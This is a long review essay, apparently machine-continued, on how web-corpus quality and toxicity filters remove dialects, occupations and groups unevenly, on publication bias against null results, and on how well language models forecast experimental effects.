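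Heuristic rules filter pages by features such as length and punctuation. C4's rules dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and pages with fewer than five sentences. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, which other developers borrowed, limit page length, word length, repetition and symbols, and require common words such as "the" and "with". Such rules often remove pages with little running prose, such as price lists and photographers' portfolios.

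A perplexity filter measures how badly a small language model, built from a reference text such as Wikipedia, predicts the page. For a page of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log P(word | the four words before it)).

CCNet, a set of tools for cleaning Common Crawl, ranks pages by perplexity and divides them into thirds. A perplexity of 200 means that a language model predicted the text as badly, on average, as if it had to pick each word from 200 equally likely ones. Pages rank highest when their word sequences are most typical of an encyclopedia.

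Trained quality classifiers compare two sets of text. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted as the good set, and random Common Crawl pages as the bad set. The classifier gives each page a score of

1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))),

where the x's record the words and phrases on the page. Training sets b and the weights w so that the good set scores near 1 and the random pages near 0. Some builders then apply a cutoff, while others, including OpenAI for GPT-3, sample pages with a probability that depends on the score. Toxicity classifiers work in much the same way, but learn from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless.

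Newer classifiers use other standards for good text. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model rated sample pages for educational value, and a small classifier learned to reproduce the ratings. DCLM, another open corpus, uses a classifier trained with answers to instructions and explanations for laypeople as its examples of good text.

A classifier can pick up any difference between its two training sets, including differences unrelated to quality. In an experiment in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the good set happened to contain shorter texts, and the classifier learned to score short texts higher. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted pages in the style of Wikipedia and ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier again. Its decision changed for about 7% of them, letting in pages it would otherwise have excluded.

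### How losses build up over several filters

Corpus builders usually apply several of these filters in a row. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how many web pages with comment sections pass the filters of Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. The heuristic rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filters kept 40.4% of the pages that passed those rules, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so about 5.5% passed all three stages. The researchers had replaced the comments on these pages with their own text. With the ordinary comments in place, the overall rate was 7.2%.

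A low survival rate is not a bias in itself, since many of the pages were not in English and the builders wanted an English corpus. But if a second kind of page passed each stage at 80% of the rates above, only 28 out of 1,000 would remain, and pages of the first kind would be almost twice as likely to survive.

Strict filters also make small differences between groups of writers matter more. If two groups' quality scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the second group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower, a cutoff that keeps 90% of the first group keeps 86% of the second, a ratio of 1.05. A cutoff that keeps 10% of the first group keeps 6.9% of the second, a ratio of 1.44.

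Most audits run each filter separately on the same raw text. Two filters may remove the same pages, so the rates from these audits can't be multiplied like those for Dolma 3.

### What C4's blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues could isolate the blocklist's effect because they had a version of C4 made with every other filter. That version contained 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for those that stayed.

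The filter removes a page that contains even one listed word, so longer pages are more likely to be removed. If each word had a one in 10,000 chance of being on the list, the filter would remove 4% of 430-word pages and 13% of 1,400-word pages. If a founder swears once in a long, frank account, the filter removes the whole account.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages removed by the blocklist into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms they tested, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages. They then read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

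They also estimated the dialect of each page with a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were in White-aligned English, 0.07% in African American English and 0.09% in Hispanic-aligned English.

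### What a quality classifier rewards

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 quality filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they cover similar subjects all over the country, and each belongs to a place with known demographics.

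In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took away 5.

The researchers then compared the average scores of 968 schools. A school scored 1 point higher if the surrounding county was 14 percentage points more urban, if the share of local adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, or if local homes cost twice as much. Each effect is small, but these traits often occur together. By the study's coefficients, schools in a fully urban county would score about 12 points higher than schools in a fully rural one if the urban county also had homes worth four times as much and a share of graduates 50 percentage points higher. But all the factors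 together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter favored schools with more money because they produce better writing. They compared its scores with other measures of quality and found little agreement. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. For 12,100 essays from an English exam, the examiners' marks had a correlation of only 0.12 with the filter's scores, which depended far more on the essay question. Essays scored 67 points above those on the baseline question if they discussed whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

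The result for news also means that a filter like this one would do nothing to offset the loss of reputable sites that have withdrawn from crawling.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered much more of the web than school newspapers by using the pages on which people and organisations describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with such a page, extracted the owners' subjects, occupations and locations, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. They tested most of the classifiers at two settings, a strict one that kept only the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that removed only the bottom 10%.

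The quality classifiers selected pages largely by subject. On its strict setting, a GPT-3-style classifier kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites and 37% of those from game developers' sites. On its lenient setting, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone gave high scores to pages from composers, conductors and sopranos, and low scores to those from wedding planners. All five model-based quality filters scored pages from less prestigious occupations slightly lower.

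The Gopher rules removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages, compared with 16% of counsellors', probably because designers show their work in pictures. Nearly every filter removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', contrary to what the researchers had expected. Businesses had shorter and more repetitive pages.

Language filters remove pages from parts of Asia at the highest rates. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a basic test for English. Some pages also contained other languages, and some had English passages full of local names that the filter failed to recognise. Subject explains part of the gap, because 29% of the East Asian sites were in a cluster about equipment and product quality that scored low everywhere. But Asian pages still had the lowest language scores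 after the researchers controlled for subject and length.

The filters' rankings depended on the method of comparison as well as the reference text. Two filters built from Wikipedia, one a classifier and the other based on perplexity, ranked subjects differently (a correlation of 0.38). The perplexity filter's ranking was much closer to a language filter's (0.86), so the perplexity filter may mostly be detecting whether a page consists of ordinary English sentences.

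### African American Language in 12 corpora and 16 filters

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a single language variety, African American Language, which Dodge and colleagues call African American English. The variety has its own consistent grammar. For example, speakers can leave out "is", as in "he running", and they use "be" for habits, as in "he be driving".

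The researchers first looked for the dialect in 12 open corpora, using the same classifier as the C4 audit, and found very little in any of them. It made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2 (which has had little filtering), 0.12% in Dolma, 0.07% in C4 and 0.007% in the first RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu it made up 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages from a larger corpus, FineWeb, that passed the educational classifier. About 0.03% of FineWeb documents were labelled as African American Language, and these were only about a thirtieth as likely to pass as documents in general. The ratio is rough because the FineWeb share comes from a sample, but the effect is far larger than that of C4's blocklist.

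Three native speakers who had studied linguistics judged 1,054 texts from C4. They found identifiable features of African American Language in only 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in an even smaller share of those with higher probabilities. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The true share is therefore probably lower than these counts, and the 42% removal rate in the C4 audit partly reflects pages that are not in the dialect. The blocklist did reduce genuine dialect, however, because all 17 features in a separate grammatical analysis, such as the missing "is", became less frequent.

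Among the texts in filtered C4 that did have features of African American Language, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents the classifier had labelled shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which don't represent everyday speech well. A model trained on C4 therefore learns from little African American Language, much of which is imitation or performance.

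The annotators also rated 28.9% of the dialect texts in filtered C4 as inappropriate for a model to produce, and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. These figures are much less reliable. The annotators agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text, but their agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance. Both rates were higher in the version without the blocklist, so the blocklist removed some harmful text, as intended.

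Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, half in African American Language and half in White Mainstream English, according to the dialect classifier. The filters included a language filter, a toxicity classifier, a perplexity filter, several classifiers with different reference texts, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and filters that ask a large language model to rate each page. They put all the scores on a common scale and compared the averages. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the White Mainstream English documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains so little dialect.

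The count of 13 shows the direction of the differences but not their size, and how much text a filter removes also depends on its cutoff. Document length may explain part of the result. The African American Language documents were about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan et al. and Lucy et al. both found that most quality classifiers score longer documents higher.

A second experiment compared three sources of African American Language: transcripts of conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than either of the others, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. So most of these filters favour the most natural speech, but hardly any transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Their figures support this, because C4 would have contained only about 0.11%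 African American Language even without its blocklist.

### Newer audits, and women and men

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tests seven filters on sentences from Common Crawl that name real people, whose gender and origin the researchers looked up. All five harm filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. C4's blocklist, for instance, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The two quality classifiers removed far more mentions overall, and removed those of men more often. The one that used pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men.

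Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the harm to women, but in a corpus built with both kinds of filter, the quality classifier would probably affect the balance more. The table gives survival ratios calculated from the published figures.

| Filter | Text compared | Survival ratio | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 blocklist | African American vs White-aligned English | 0.62 | Dodge and colleagues |
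| C4 blocklist | Hispanic-aligned vs White-aligned English | 0.72 | Dodge and colleagues |
| Gopher rules | Jewellery designers' vs counsellors' pages | 0.69 | Lucy and colleagues |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | African American Language vs all documents | about 0.03 | Deas and colleagues |
| C4 blocklist | Mentions of Western women vs Western men | 0.98 | Stranisci and Hardmeier |
| Reddit-links classifier | Mentions of Western women vs Western men | 1.21 | Stranisci and Hardmeier |

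A follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four harm filters and reported that they flag transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. The filter evidence for this comes mainly from C4's blocklist, which flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender terms and 48.5% of those with cisgender terms, while a list of slurs flagged slightly fewer of the transgender sentences. The blocklist also flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, but the toxicity classifier used for Dolma flagged only 8.1%.

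The rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't give the chance that a filter will remove a sentence about a transgender person from a corpus. Two linguistics students said they would keep 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. But the researchers had chosen those sentences to include many that the automated systems disagreed on, so the figure for all flagged text could be lower.

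Filters for smaller languages have had less scrutiny. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which presents a corpus of Somali web text, scores pages by how many of their five-character sequences also occur in Wikipedia. This lowers the rank of news with many Somali names, as the paper acknowledges, although those names are much of what a reader would want from Somali news.

Commercial developers rarely publish enough for anyone to audit their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that descriptions of filtering had become vaguer over time. Some dataset builders now do part of the audit themselves. *CuraWeb* (2026) labelled pages by subject and by nine measures of quality before cleaning them, to track which subjects each cleaning step removed.

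### What filtering gains

Unlike the audits, studies of the benefits of filtering usually involve training models. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that filtering gave models an advantage on standard tests, and that the advantage remained on test items that did not appear in the training data.

Whether quality filtering helps can depend on the classifier. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports gains from a classifier trained on DCLM's examples of good text. In a comparison on French tests, one trained on FineWeb-Edu's ratings did no better than leaving the data unfiltered.

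Model size can reverse the result. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training on FineWeb-Edu with training on RefinedWeb, a more lightly filtered corpus. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. A filter chosen because it helps a small model may therefore hurt a larger one.

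*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* attributes the gains from classifiers to discarding the worst pages, not to how closely the remaining pages resemble the good set. The best cutoff depended on how much computing power was available for training. Lucy and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Gao in which aggressive quality filtering made models worse at some tasks. If most of the benefit comes from removing junk, a developer could perhaps use a more lenient cutoff and keep more unusual but sound writing, though nobody seems to have measured how much of the gain would remain.

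The main evidence on toxicity filters is a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues. As Stranisci and colleagues summarise it, models trained on filtered text produced less unsafe output but scored lower on standard tests. They were also worse at recognising toxic text, which matters if a developer wants to use them as moderators. For text about AI, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that filtering brought only marginal gains once positive examples had been added.

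Standard tests are a poor measure of the harm a filter does. Deas and colleagues point out that these tests draw on material such as academic exams and video captions, which contain little African American Language. A filter could remove all African American Language from the training data without lowering the scores. Some tests also resemble the text that filters keep. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, FineWeb-Edu overlapped with three popular tests more than the other training corpora did, because it and the tests both contain encyclopedic passages.

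### Whether the removals change a model

None of the audits trained one model with the removed text and another without it. Dodge and colleagues expected models to perform poorly on text from the groups whose writing was filtered out of C4, but they did not test this. They examined a question-answering model built on one trained on C4. Across 294,000 questions in which it had to choose between people of two ethnicities, the model tended to link "Jewish" with good things and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The researchers say this correlation does not establish a cause. The correlation also concerns text that C4 kept, and the skew may have existed before filtering.

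Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues in which similar filtering of identity terms made a trained model worse on text from the affected community. This is secondhand evidence that filtering reduces a model's skill with a group's language, but it doesn't show that filtering changes what the model learns about the group.

Researchers could test whether filtering out African American Language makes models worse at processing it. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the blocklist applied, so someone could train one model on each version, using equal amounts of text, and test both on transcripts of the dialect. The difference might be hard to detect, though, because the blocklist only reduces the share of documents in the dialect from 0.11% to 0.07%. The models in *The Magic Correlations* offer a stronger contrast, since by Deas and colleagues' count,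 RefinedWeb has about 130 times as large a share of these documents as FineWeb-Edu. Those two corpora differ in many other ways, so a gap in performance would not prove that the missing dialect caused it, but finding no gap would be informative.

The audits sort text by who wrote it, whom it mentions or what it is about, but not by how events turned out, so nobody knows whether filters remove more accounts of failure than of success. The results in *AboutMe* give some reason to suspect that they do. The GPT-3-style classifier kept 27% of the pages from news and media sites on its strict setting, nearly three times the average, and removed 16% of the pages from personal blogs on its lenient setting, compared with an average of 10%. Companies that grow get into the news, while the founder of a failed company is more likely to write about it on a blog.

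## Published science and its missing null results

Researchers who study science have sorted text by how events turned out for decades, which the filter audits did not do. They have good evidence that null results, which show no clear effect, are much less likely than positive ones to reach a journal. Lee (2026) predicts in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that language models inherit this bias and so overestimate how often experiments succeed. Models do exaggerate some results, but the newest direct forecasts are close to calibrated. Nobody has yet traced a forecasting error to null results missing from a corpus.

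### How many null results go missing

In 2014 Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits started from a list of social science experiments that the US National Science Foundation had funded, so they knew about the studies that never led to a paper, much as Wald knew how many planes had set out. According to Lee, researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. Chauhan (2026) reports in *Dead Science Walking* that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one, and 40 points more likely to publish it.

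If researchers wrote up about 33% of the null results and 93% of the strong ones, the survival ratio at the write-up stage is about 2.8. The ratio for publication must be at least 2.2, because researchers can't have published more nulls than they wrote up. It would be 3 if they published only a fifth of the nulls.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports. A journal accepts a Registered Report for its question and method, before anyone has seen the results, so a null result can't sink the paper. Lee gives the shares with a positive result as 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. If the Registered Reports show how often psychologists' hypotheses really succeed, the odds formula gives

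survival ratio = (0.96 / 0.04) / (0.44 / 0.56) ≈ 24 / 0.79 ≈ 30.

This would make a positive result about 30 times as likely as a null result to enter the literature. The figure is imprecise because 4% of 152 is only about six papers, and sampling error alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 12 to 80.

It is also an imperfect estimate of how many null results go missing, because the two groups of papers may test different hypotheses. Researchers might choose a Registered Report for a risky idea or to check a doubtful finding. If 70% of the hypotheses in standard papers were right, the ratio would be about 10.

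Flexible analysis is another problem. A researcher with a null result can try a different outcome measure, drop some participants or look at a subgroup until something reaches statistical significance. The study then enters the literature as a positive. Suppose that 44 of every 100 tests give a positive result and 56 give a null, and that researchers turn a share c of the nulls into positives. Then

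24 = [(44 + 56c) / (56 × (1 − c))] × survival ratio.

If researchers turn half of the nulls into positives, the survival ratio falls to about 9. If they turn 80% into positives, it falls to about 3, which is roughly what the funded experiments suggest. If they turn none into positives, a ratio of 3 would raise the share of positive results from 44% to only 70%. So unless psychologists discard far more nulls than the researchers in the 2014 study did, much of the gap between 44% and 96% must come from safer hypotheses or from nulls that became positives.

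An unpublished null result is missing from a language model's training text, though the model may have learned from other text how often studies fail. But a null result presented as a positive one adds a misleading claim to the training text.

Positive results also dominate outside psychology. Lee cites Fanelli's analysis of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share with positive results stayed above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. In a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve fluid flow equations, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods. But 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, which can turn a null result into a positive one without any change to the new method's own results.

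Some null results are published in wording that makes them sound positive. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding about randomised trials with no statistically significant effect on their main outcome: about 60% of their abstracts contained spin, wording that overstates a treatment's benefits. Abstracts are free to read, while many full articles are behind paywalls, so a corpus built from the web probably includes many papers only as abstracts.

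### The null result gap

Chauhan is concerned with "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. The paper defines a null result gap for the literature that such a system uses. For a hypothesis h,

Δ = Pr(the literature presents h as positive | h is published) − Pr(h is true or replicates | h is published).

For psychology, Chauhan puts the first term at 0.92 and the second at 0.36, a gap of 0.56. The 0.92 is an assumption, while the 0.36 comes from a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies and got the original result in about 36% of them. Chauhan also gives gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates.

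Both terms of the gap cover only published hypotheses, so it equals the share of these that are false but presented as positive, minus the share that are true but presented as null. Despite its name, it does not measure how many nulls are missing. The table illustrates this with three imaginary fields. In each, researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their test detects 80% of the true ones and gives a false positive for 5% of the rest.

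| Field | Published studies | Presented as positive | Actually true | Null result gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect tests, only positives published | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Imperfect tests, everything published | 1,000 | 12.5% | 10% | 0.025 |
| Imperfect tests, only positives published | 125 | 100% | 64% | 0.36 |

The field with perfect tests has lost 900 studies and has no gap, while the field in the last row has lost 875 and has a gap of 0.36. Withholding nulls widens the gap only by making false positives a larger share of what remains. Psychology's gap of 0.56 is therefore evidence that many published positives are unreliable, but it is rough evidence, because a replication can fail even when the original finding was true, for example if the new study is too small. To forecast a new experiment, a model needs the share of all attempted tests that succeed, which the gap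 does not provide.

Chauhan then argues that an AI scientist system makes the distortion worse when it retrieves papers, writes about them and evaluates the result. He assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is about 2.18, but acknowledges that they are not measurements of any system. Their connection to publication bias is loose. The 1.3 rests on a study in which models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26 to 73% of cases, which is a different error from preferring positive results to null ones. The 1.2 rests partly on the tendency of models acting as judges to favour whichever answer comes first.

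Chauhan notes that even multipliers of 1.1 would amplify the gap by a third. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the product cannot represent a system that corrects for publication bias. For psychology, the baseline multipliers give a result of 1.22, although no gap can exceed 1. Chauhan responds that the result is an index, not a probability.

There is better evidence that models overlook corrections to the record. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns, and none of the reports mentioned these problems. Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control wears it out. A large replication in 2016 found little support for the theory, but a system that retrieves only earlier papers would find a coherent body of positive evidence and might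 propose new treatments based on it. This is a real risk for retrieval, but the model itself has probably also learned from the many later texts about the failed replication.

### What would count as inherited optimism

Lee proposes an experiment but did not run one. Researchers would select 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and give several models only what was known when each trial began. The models would estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects them to give systematically higher probabilities to trials that went on to fail.

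That comparison could make a perfectly calibrated model look optimistic. If one trial in ten succeeds and a model gives every trial a 10% chance, its average forecast for the failed trials is still 10%. Lee would also measure AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. This depends only on the ranking, so adding 20 percentage points to every forecast would not change it. A better test would compare the average forecast for all the trials with the share that succeeded. It would also need trials whose results came out after the model's training data ended.

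Lee also suggests a study that comes closer to testing the cause, in which researchers would measure publication bias and models' forecasting errors in several fields of medicine to see whether the errors are largest where the literature is most skewed. Because fields differ in other ways too, a correlation would not prove the theory, but finding none would count against it.

### Forecasts from simulated participants

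Most tests of models' forecasts have used social science experiments. An early example is *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), which compared forecasts of effect sizes in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. However, forecasts can correlate highly with results and still exaggerate the effects by any amount, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged.

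In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their plans in advance. The team prompted GPT-4 to answer as different Americans would after seeing each version of the survey, rather than to forecast the results directly. They then calculated the effect from the difference between the simulated answers. Across the 476 effects in the working paper, the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.85.

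*Nature* published the final version in 2026, with slightly different totals of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain all of it. But the predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes.

Inherited optimism would produce this pattern, but so could the simulation method. Simulated participants tend to give nearly identical answers, which can inflate standardised effect sizes. A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If the averages differ by half a point, the effect size is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, but 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

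Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, used four models to simulate 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project, with 1,000 responses per setting. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 simulated effect sizes exceeded 4 and the largest was 21.6, while none in Many Labs 2 or the original studies exceeded 2. Effects usually became smaller as the temperature rose and the answers varied more.

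The experiment shows that the method can cause large overestimates even without publication bias, but not how much of GPT-4's overestimate had the same cause. The variance problem affects standardised effects, but a simulation could also exaggerate the raw difference between groups, perhaps because simulated participants pay closer attention to the survey than real ones do.

The 14 studies also provide a small test of whether models repeat the claims of the original papers. Nine of the findings had held up in Many Labs 2 and five had not. A model that had learned only the original claims should reproduce both kinds. From the published scores, Mistral 7B at a temperature of 1 reproduced five of seven findings that had held up and one of four that had not. GPT-4o at the same temperature reproduced two of six that had held up and three of four that had not. These totals are below 14 because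 some simulations produced unusable answers. The researchers also counted a simulation as a failed replication if its answers were too similar to calculate an effect, which may understate how often the models reproduced the original findings. The models could also have learned the Many Labs 2 results, which came out in 2018.

Larger simulations have similar problems with effect sizes. *The AI interviewer* describes a GPT-4 simulation of 154 psychology experiments that recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions (cases where one factor changes the effect of another). It also distorted the effect sizes. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) improved simulations by training models on individual participants' answers from 210 past experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). Some of the error therefore seems to come from how models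 imitate respondents, separately from what they have learned about science.

### Direct forecasts from study plans

Researchers can avoid the simulation problem by asking a model to state the effect it expects. Vivalt (2026) did this in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, using preregistrations and analysis plans, mostly for randomised trials. The results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models had no web access. For each effect, the models gave an average forecast and a range.

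The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested fairly only on results released since May, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average of the other papers.

To check for exaggeration, Vivalt fitted a line through the reported effects plotted against the forecasts. A slope of 1 would mean that when one forecast is 0.10 higher than another, the reported effect is also 0.10 higher on average. On the results released since May, the slopes were 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra, so the forecasts overstated the differences between effects by about 11 to 16%. Random variation in a model's answers can also flatten the line, but this probably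 had little effect on Astra's slope, because its forecasts correlated at 0.99 when Vivalt repeated the same requests.

Vivalt also grouped the forecasts by size and found that average forecasts were fairly close to average results, which a slope alone cannot show. For five of the six models, 74.7 to 82.9% of the reported effects fell within the range that should contain 80% of them. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, the figure was only 65.3%. These models were much better calibrated than those that Hobor and colleagues asked for population statistics, though the tasks are very different.

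These results are strong evidence against a large optimism about reported results, but the sample is itself selected. It includes a study only if a paper came out, and an outcome only if the paper reported it in a usable form. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions that a model had drafted from the plans and could match 5,307 of them to a result. Many of the others probably went unmatched for innocent reasons, such as a paper measuring the outcome differently, but some may concern null results that the researchers left out.

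Suppose the planned outcomes have an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations, while the published ones average 0.15. A model that had learned only from papers might forecast 0.15 and look perfectly calibrated against published results, but its forecast would be 50% too high for someone deciding whether to run the trial. Testing a model's forecasts of business success on the ventures in its own corpus has the same problem.

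Vivalt acknowledges that the sample includes only reported results, but suggests that its large share of randomised trials may reduce selective reporting. Leaked results seem a smaller worry. The models did not report recalling any results in the sample, although they did recall some from papers Vivalt had excluded. They also still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones they had forecast best. Forecasting every planned outcome in a set of trials whose organisers had committed to publishing them all could reduce the remaining uncertainty.

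### Forecasts that look too pessimistic

In biology, a large test found errors in the opposite direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces the EDB-Bio benchmark, built from three datasets. Tahoe-100M records how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells. DepMap records which genes cancer cells need to grow. The GWAS Catalog lists published links between genetic variants and human traits.

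Each question gives a model a hypothesis, such as "this drug increases the activity of this gene in this type of cell", along with up to 16 related results. The model estimates the probability that an experiment it has not seen supports the hypothesis. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were supported.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had Brier scores of 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They separated good hypotheses from bad ones reasonably well (AUROC of 0.752 and 0.737, where guessing gives 0.5), but their probabilities were systematically too low. The table gives their Brier scores and average calibration errors for each collection.

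| Data | Positive results in the source | Brier score, Opus 5 | Brier score, GPT-5.6-Sol | Calibration error, Opus 5 | Calibration error, GPT-5.6-Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tahoe-100M | about 9% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DepMap | 9.7% | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| GWAS Catalog | nearly all | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The test's artificial 50% base rate probably explains much of the models' error. In Tahoe-100M and DepMap, which record null results as well as positive ones, only about one measurement in ten is positive. A forecaster who knew only this would predict 10% every time and score 0.41 on the balanced questions. The models' errors were largest on these two collections and smaller on the GWAS Catalog, which consists almost entirely of positive findings. The models seem to have assumed low base rates that were reasonable for the real experiments but wrong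 for the test.

The published errors also imply a rough average forecast of 17% on Tahoe-100M (50% minus 33 points), if nearly all the error there is in the low direction. That is higher than the natural rate of about 9%, but half of the hypotheses in the test were true and came with some supporting evidence, so a well-calibrated forecaster who assumed the natural rate would also average more than 9%. The result therefore gives little sign that these models expect most experiments to succeed. It can't rule out that they overestimate the natural rate by a smaller amount, which would still look like pessimism on a balanced test.

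Some evidence counts against this explanation. When the researchers told the models to start from a 50% prior, calibration improved only modestly and the ranking got worse. The models may have had trouble applying the instruction, or they may have misjudged the evidence as well as the base rate. In a separate analysis, all the untrained models changed their estimates too much after each new result.

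### Recalibrating the forecasts

Igoe and colleagues also adjusted the probabilities after the fact with Platt scaling, which replaces each stated probability p with a new one, q:

log[q / (1 − q)] = a × log[p / (1 − p)] + b.

They estimated a and b from half of the questions in each collection, applied them to the other half, then swapped the halves. If the only problem were a wrong base rate, a would be 1 and b would be the logarithm of the factor by which the odds were off. Raising the base rate from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by 9, so a forecast of 10% becomes 50% and one of 30% becomes about 79%.

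The adjustment improved Opus 5's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 0.288 to 0.206, while AUROC barely changed. Most of the models' disadvantage against a constant forecast of 50% therefore came from the scale of their probabilities rather than their ranking of the hypotheses. But the adjustment needs known outcomes from the same kind of experiment. If those outcomes came from a literature missing its null results, the adjustment would fit the forecasts to that literature's bias.

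The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 96,000 questions of the same kind and rewarded it for a low Brier score. Training improved the model's score from 0.334 to 0.193 when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. A version that output a single number instead of text scored 0.177, better than the recalibrated frontier models.

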